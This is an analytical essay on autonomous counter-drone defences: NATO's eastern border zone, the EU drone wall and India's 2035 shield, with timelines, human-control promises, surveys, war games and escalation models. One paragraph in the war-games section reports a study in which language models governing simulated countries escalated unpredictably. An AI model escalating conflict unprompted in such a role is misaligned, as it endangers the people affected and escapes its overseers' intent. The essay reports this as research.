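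The schedule for NATO's robotic border zone has become more modest. In January 2026 Brigadier General Thomas Lowin, of NATO's land command, described the concept in a German newspaper, which reported that the zone should be operational by the end of 2027. Ukrainska Pravda's *NATO plans unmanned robotic zone on border with Russia and Belarus* (2026) adds "if possible". By December, NATO was promising an initial counter-drone capability in 2027, according to *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year* (Adamowski, 2026). Eight countries will join first. One of them is Latvia, where individual sites still have no date, according to *NATO Sets 2027 Goal for Eastern Flank Drone Defense* (Teige, 2026).

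Officers agree that people will control lethal force, but they don't all promise the same kind of control. Lowin said that any decision to use lethal weapons would "always be under human responsibility", according to AFP's *NATO wants 'automated' defences along borders with Russia* (2026). TechRadar reports that operators will have the final say on whether a drone may strike, which amounts to human confirmation. Lowin's wording would also fit a commander who switches on an automatic gun for the night and is responsible for whatever it hits. His list of equipment for the zone included automatic air defences. Neither statement is a forecast for 2035 or a commitment that binds NATO's members.

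The members also have different rules on when autonomous sensors may fire weapons. Brigadier Chris Gent, who works on new technology at NATO's land command, told Defense News in May 2026 that this is one remaining hurdle. Suppose country A allows automatic fire at attack drones and country B requires an operator's approval. A's radar detects a drone, but the nearest launcher is in B and the wreckage would fall in B. The network must be set in advance to apply B's rule, or A's software will in effect fire B's weapon without that approval. The simplest safe setting is the strictest rule of any country involved, but then one cautious member can slow its neighbours' response.

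*NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that NATO planned to test this kind of link between at least two countries by the end of 2026. A successful test would show that the data can cross a border in time, but it would not settle which country's officer must approve the shot.

Along much of this border, staffing is a stronger reason for autonomy than speed. Major Ben Schiff, who manages the data network, told TechRadar that "we don't have a million pilots". Cannon that reach 1.5 kilometres would have to stand 3 kilometres apart, so an unbroken line would need almost 1,200. If each cannon had its own console, staffed around the clock by five people, the line would need about 5,800 operators, compared with about 580 if ten cannon shared a console. Most of the reduction in staff therefore comes from having each operator oversee more weapons, as long as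 few of the weapons have targets at the same moment.

### The European drone wall

In October 2025, the European Commission scheduled the European Drone Defence Initiative (the official name of the "drone wall") to launch early in 2026, reach initial capacity by the end of that year, and be fully operational by the end of 2027. Detection is due before interception, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission wants drone defence system by end of 2027*.

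The formal steps have taken longer than that timetable allowed. On 28 September 2026 EU governments named a joint drone and counter-drone project as one of their first five defence projects of common interest, according to the Council of the EU's *European defence industry* (2026). That left three months to reach initial capacity on time. The Commission's proposal had included 26 EU members, Norway and Ukraine, according to Reuters' *EU Commission proposes five major cross-border defence projects* (2026).

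The funding is also small compared with the plans. The five projects share €325 million, while the Commission estimates that the counter-drone work alone will cost €3.5 billion to €5 billion up to 2033, according to Unmanned Airspace's *European Commission EDPCI C-UAS projects* (2026). An equal share of €65 million would cover less than 2 per cent of that, so national governments would have to provide nearly all the rest. The EU has separately set aside about €549 million for surveillance and counter-drone equipment at its borders, including €130 million announced in October (The Brussels Times' *EU boosts counter-drone efforts with €130m funding injection* (2026) lists the three instalments). That money is for equipping border forces and does not fund an integrated wall.

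The best reason to doubt the 2027 date is a leaked EU report, which found that counter-drone investment grew sixfold in 2025 but that only a third of programmes will deliver by 2030 (Euronews, *Only one in three EU counter-drone systems on track, report warns*, 2026). The report attributes this to fragmented buying and an industry that struggles to keep up with drone technology. A study for the European Parliament (2026) similarly found that earlier EU schemes for defence cooperation had made only incremental progress. Some countries may have good defences by the end of 2027, but a complete European network looks unlikely by then.

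Europe also plans to start intercepting drones before it has finished rehearsing what to do afterwards. The European Defence Agency held a tabletop exercise in Portugal on how to make a downed armed drone safe and preserve evidence of who sent it. A war game will follow in 2027 and a field trial in 2028, according to Großwald's *EDA's European Vigilant Shield Rehearses What Follows a Downed Weaponised Drone* (2026). These procedures matter more if interception is fully automatic, because no operator will know what the drone did before it fell.

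### A promise for 2035

In August 2025 Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised that Mission Sudarshan Chakra would protect the country's important places by 2035, including civilian ones such as hospitals and railways. He did not promise that its weapons would fire without a person's approval. Eight days later, India's defence research agency tested part of an air defence system off the coast of Odisha. Two kinds of missile and a laser, controlled from one command centre, destroyed three drones at different ranges and heights. The test supports the claim that different weapons can share a control system.

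| Programme | Announced goal | Funding | Tests | In service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's eastern-flank initiative | Initial counter-drone capability in 2027 | Mainly national defence budgets | Trials in Lithuania, Finland and Latvia | Some national sensors and weapons, but not the whole network |
| European Drone Defence Initiative | Full operation by the end of 2027 | Part of €325 million, border funds and national money | National and NATO trials | National equipment, but not the whole network |
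| Mission Sudarshan Chakra | Important sites protected by 2035 | No figure in Modi's announcement | Three drones destroyed in one 2025 test | Existing air defences, but not the full shield |

Counter-drone equipment is becoming easier to buy. In November 2026 NATO (2026) opened a marketplace to speed up purchases. But a programme can buy a radar and connect it to a launcher without authorising the software to fire, so it could meet every date in the table and still keep a person at every console.

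### Earlier forecasts and what happened

Israel has already missed one date for a similar defence. In February 2022 Prime Minister Naftali Bennett said that the military would begin using a laser interceptor within about a year, at first experimentally. Israeli forces shot down drones with smaller lasers in 2024, but they did not receive the first operational version of the main system, Iron Beam, until December 2025, nearly four years after Bennett's statement.

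If the European drone wall slipped by the same factor, its planned 26 months would become almost nine years, and it would be ready in mid-2034. One laser is a poor basis for predicting a continental network, but the calculation shows that equipment could be very late and still be ready by 2035. There is less time to spare for a change in law or policy that nobody has started.

In October 2025 a Romanian general at NATO's transformation command said he expected drones to be part of the forces on the eastern flank by mid-2026, with the first operational results by the Ankara summit in July (UNITED24 Media, 2025). The trials took place as planned, but in May Latvian troops were still testing ground robots, and NATO now expects only an initial counter-drone capability in 2027. The general expected the systems to enter service too soon, which is probably the most common error in official dates.

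A longer-range forecast from 2015 was more accurate. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter that year warning that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". The interceptors that now steer themselves into drones over Ukraine suggest that they were right about feasibility. They also warned that such weapons would become cheap and common. Automatic guidance has become so, but on the public evidence, weapons that choose targets without a human order have not.

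### What experts and the public were asked

Surveys of experts provide more information about attitudes than about dates. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019 and found that 58 per cent strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, while 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics. These researchers understood the software, but few specialised in air defence, and their disapproval does not predict what armies will buy.

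The largest surveys on timing ask about AI in general, and small changes in wording can move the answer by decades. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when there would be a 50% chance that machines could outperform people. The combined answer was 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, although an occupation is largely a set of tasks. "Autonomous air defence by 2035" is even more open to interpretation, because it could mean a camera that turns by itself or a cannon that fires over a town without human supervision.

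A useful forecasting question would specify what counts as the event and who must confirm it, so that forecasters all answer the same question. An example is "Before 1 January 2036, will a government publicly confirm that defences at a fixed site in a country at peace have destroyed a drone with no person approving or watching the engagement?" Secrecy would still bias the result towards no, because a government might destroy a drone this way without confirming it.

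Public surveys on autonomous weapons mostly cover their use in war. An Ipsos poll in 28 countries, published in 2021, found that 61 per cent of respondents opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war and 21 per cent supported it. The question didn't distinguish between anti-missile guns and robots that hunt soldiers.

In 2015 the Open Roboethics initiative, a Canadian research group, surveyed about 1,000 people in 54 countries and distinguished between using lethal autonomous weapons for attack and for defence. Of those surveyed, 56 per cent opposed developing or using the weapons at all and 85 per cent opposed using them for attack, so about 29 per cent seem to have accepted them for defence only. The participants volunteered online, so they may not represent the public, and they probably understood "defence" in different ways.

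Opposition also weakens when people learn more about the circumstances. Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans were more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when other countries or armed groups were doing so, or when the weapons worked better than the alternatives. In a 2024 experiment, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that Americans' support depended strongly on whether they believed the weapon made more mistakes than people do. A government could therefore win support for an automatic site defence by publishing a low error rate, though one widely reported accident could reverse that. None of these surveys asked people whether they would accept such a defence over their own street, where the wreckage might hit them.

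### Games with automatic forces

A war game led to NATO's concept but did not test it. Rosenberg told Manea that US European Command simulated a Russian invasion in April 2025 and then looked for ways to counter Russia's advantage in numbers. Planners added the uncrewed defence in depth afterwards, so the game is evidence only of why they wanted it. To show that the defence works, they would need to play the same invasion with and without it, against a team trying to defeat it.

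Researchers at RAND, led by Yuna Huh Wong, came closer to testing escalation in a war game published in 2020. Players managed a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had autonomous forces. Some players gave their systems more autonomy to signal resolve, and the systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. The game shows how such escalation could happen but not how often it would, because other players might have chosen differently. It also involved much more varied forces than the guns and interceptors around one site.

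Erik Lin-Greenberg ran repeated war games in which groups of military officers and other security professionals faced similar crises. In some games the other side shot down a crewed aircraft, and in others it shot down a drone. Groups that lost a drone retaliated less severely. In a similar case in June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a planned strike, saying that the likely deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

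These results are mildly reassuring about mistakenly firing on another country's drone, and give one more reason to forbid automatic fire at anything large enough to carry a crew. But Lin-Greenberg's players were people deciding whether to retaliate, so his results do not apply if software retaliates before anyone knows that the aircraft had no crew.

In a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, five language models each ran the governments of eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. The models are now old, and deciding a country's foreign policy has little in common with labelling a radar track, so the result is almost no evidence of how site defences would behave unless a government connects the two jobs.

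### When the reply is automatic too

Suppose a neighbouring country's surveillance drone strays a few hundred metres over the border and an automatic cannon shoots it down. Some of the shells land on the neighbour's side, and the neighbour's software classes them as an attack and fires at the cannon. If the country with the cannon also has software that fires back at launchers, the two sides can keep exchanging fire before any officer learns that the drone was lost.

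Let k be the average number of further engagements that each engagement provokes. If k is below 1, the expected total, including the first, is

1 / (1 − k)

One mistake leads to an average of 1.25 engagements when k is 0.2, and 10 when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the formula no longer works, and the exchange may continue until the weapons run out or somebody stops them.

The time each reply takes matters as much as k. If each reply takes 10 seconds and officers need three minutes to discover the mistake, there could be 18 replies before they act. If a person on each side takes a minute to approve each reply, there could be three, and either person could refuse.

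For most site defences, k should be close to zero. A turret that fires only at drones within 1.5 kilometres cannot attack a launcher 20 kilometres away, and a net interceptor does no damage across the border. NATO's zone differs because it connects sensors to weapons that can strike the other side's forces. Brigadier General Jamie Murray, deputy commander of the Estonian Division, told Defense News that the zone where any movement draws fire could conceivably lie on the Russian side of the border. Human approval therefore matters most for strikes, even if software controls the guns that defend against drones.

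Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, compares such an exchange to a stock market crash. On 6 May 2010 automatic trading helped push American share prices down by about 9 per cent within minutes. Prices began to recover after a futures market paused trading in one important contract for five seconds. No outside body can pause both sides in a war, so each army would have to build its own limits. The cap of ten automatic engagements in the earlier power station example would stop one side's automatic fire even if the other side kept firing.

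The case for automatic defence is that it can make a first strike less tempting. Thomas Schelling described the underlying problem in 1960, which is that each side may attack because it fears that the other is about to. By the earlier formula for when to fire, striking first looks worthwhile once the chance of an enemy attack exceeds W / (W + L), where W is the loss from starting a war by mistake and L is the loss from waiting for the attack. This assumes that a first strike would prevent all of L.

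If W is 100 and the expected loss from a surprise attack on an undefended air base is 80, the base's commander would be tempted to strike first once the chance of an attack exceeded 56 per cent. An automatic defence that cut the loss to 10 would raise the threshold to 91 per cent, so the commander could wait for better information.

This argument is persuasive for drones, which are cheap enough to use in a surprise attack on parked aircraft. But it depends on the defence working, because a commander who trusts a faulty one may wait too long. The other side may also fear that a well-defended country can attack without risking much retaliation, which was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. A few turrets around a power station would hardly cause that fear, but defences covering all of a country's missile bases might.

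Both effects can occur in the same crisis. A defence that fires only at incoming drones gets most of the stabilising benefit with a low k. Adding automatic strikes on launchers protects the site a little better but makes a mistake much more dangerous.

### Four claims about 2035

A single forecast for "fully autonomous site defence" combines events that have very different chances of happening. Such a defence might need adequate sensors, reliable target selection, legal permission and a willing owner. If each had an independent 70 per cent chance by 2035, the chance of all four would be 24 per cent. In practice the four are linked, since better sensors would make permission more likely. The programmes, forecasts and surveys also cover different parts of the claim.

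| By 2035, with no person approving or watching | Programme dates | Forecasts and opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and track drones | EU detection due in 2026; NATO's first shared capability in 2027 | Official dates often slip, but by less than the time left |
| Jam drones | No public date | No survey found people's views on this use |
| Destroy drones in a war | NATO's wider zone was due in late 2027, with people responsible for lethal force | The 2015 letter was right about feasibility; opinion depends on error rates |
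| Destroy drones over a city in peacetime | India's 2035 goal includes civilian sites but does not promise full autonomy | Polls about war don't cover it |

Unattended detection is the most likely of these forecasts to come true, because parts of the technology already run at civil sites. Even if the EU's network arrived five years late, it would be working by the end of 2032. The main uncertainty is how well it would recognise drones.

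The technology for unattended jamming is old, and programme announcements contain little about the decision to switch it on. Forecasts should therefore give more weight to the rules, which in the United States are already much looser for the armed forces than for the police. By 2035, unattended jamming could easily be in use at a remote army base but not at an airport.

The strongest pressure is for unattended destruction in war, because jet-powered drones and mass raids leave operators so little time. The officers' promises are evidence against it, but they are policies for 2026, and a government losing power stations every week might change them quickly unless a treaty prevented it. A forecast should also distinguish guns that fire by themselves while an operator watches, which several armies already have for missiles, from guns that do so with nobody watching.

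No announced programme would allow a system to destroy drones unattended over a city in peacetime. Gent's question about a drone over Latvia, "where might it land", applies whether a person or software fires. Equipment delays of several years would make little difference, because the main obstacles are the law, falling wreckage and the rarity of real attackers. A forecaster who expects such use by 2035 needs to explain which government would permit it, and why that government would not instead take control of the drone, catch it in a net or add a few more operators.
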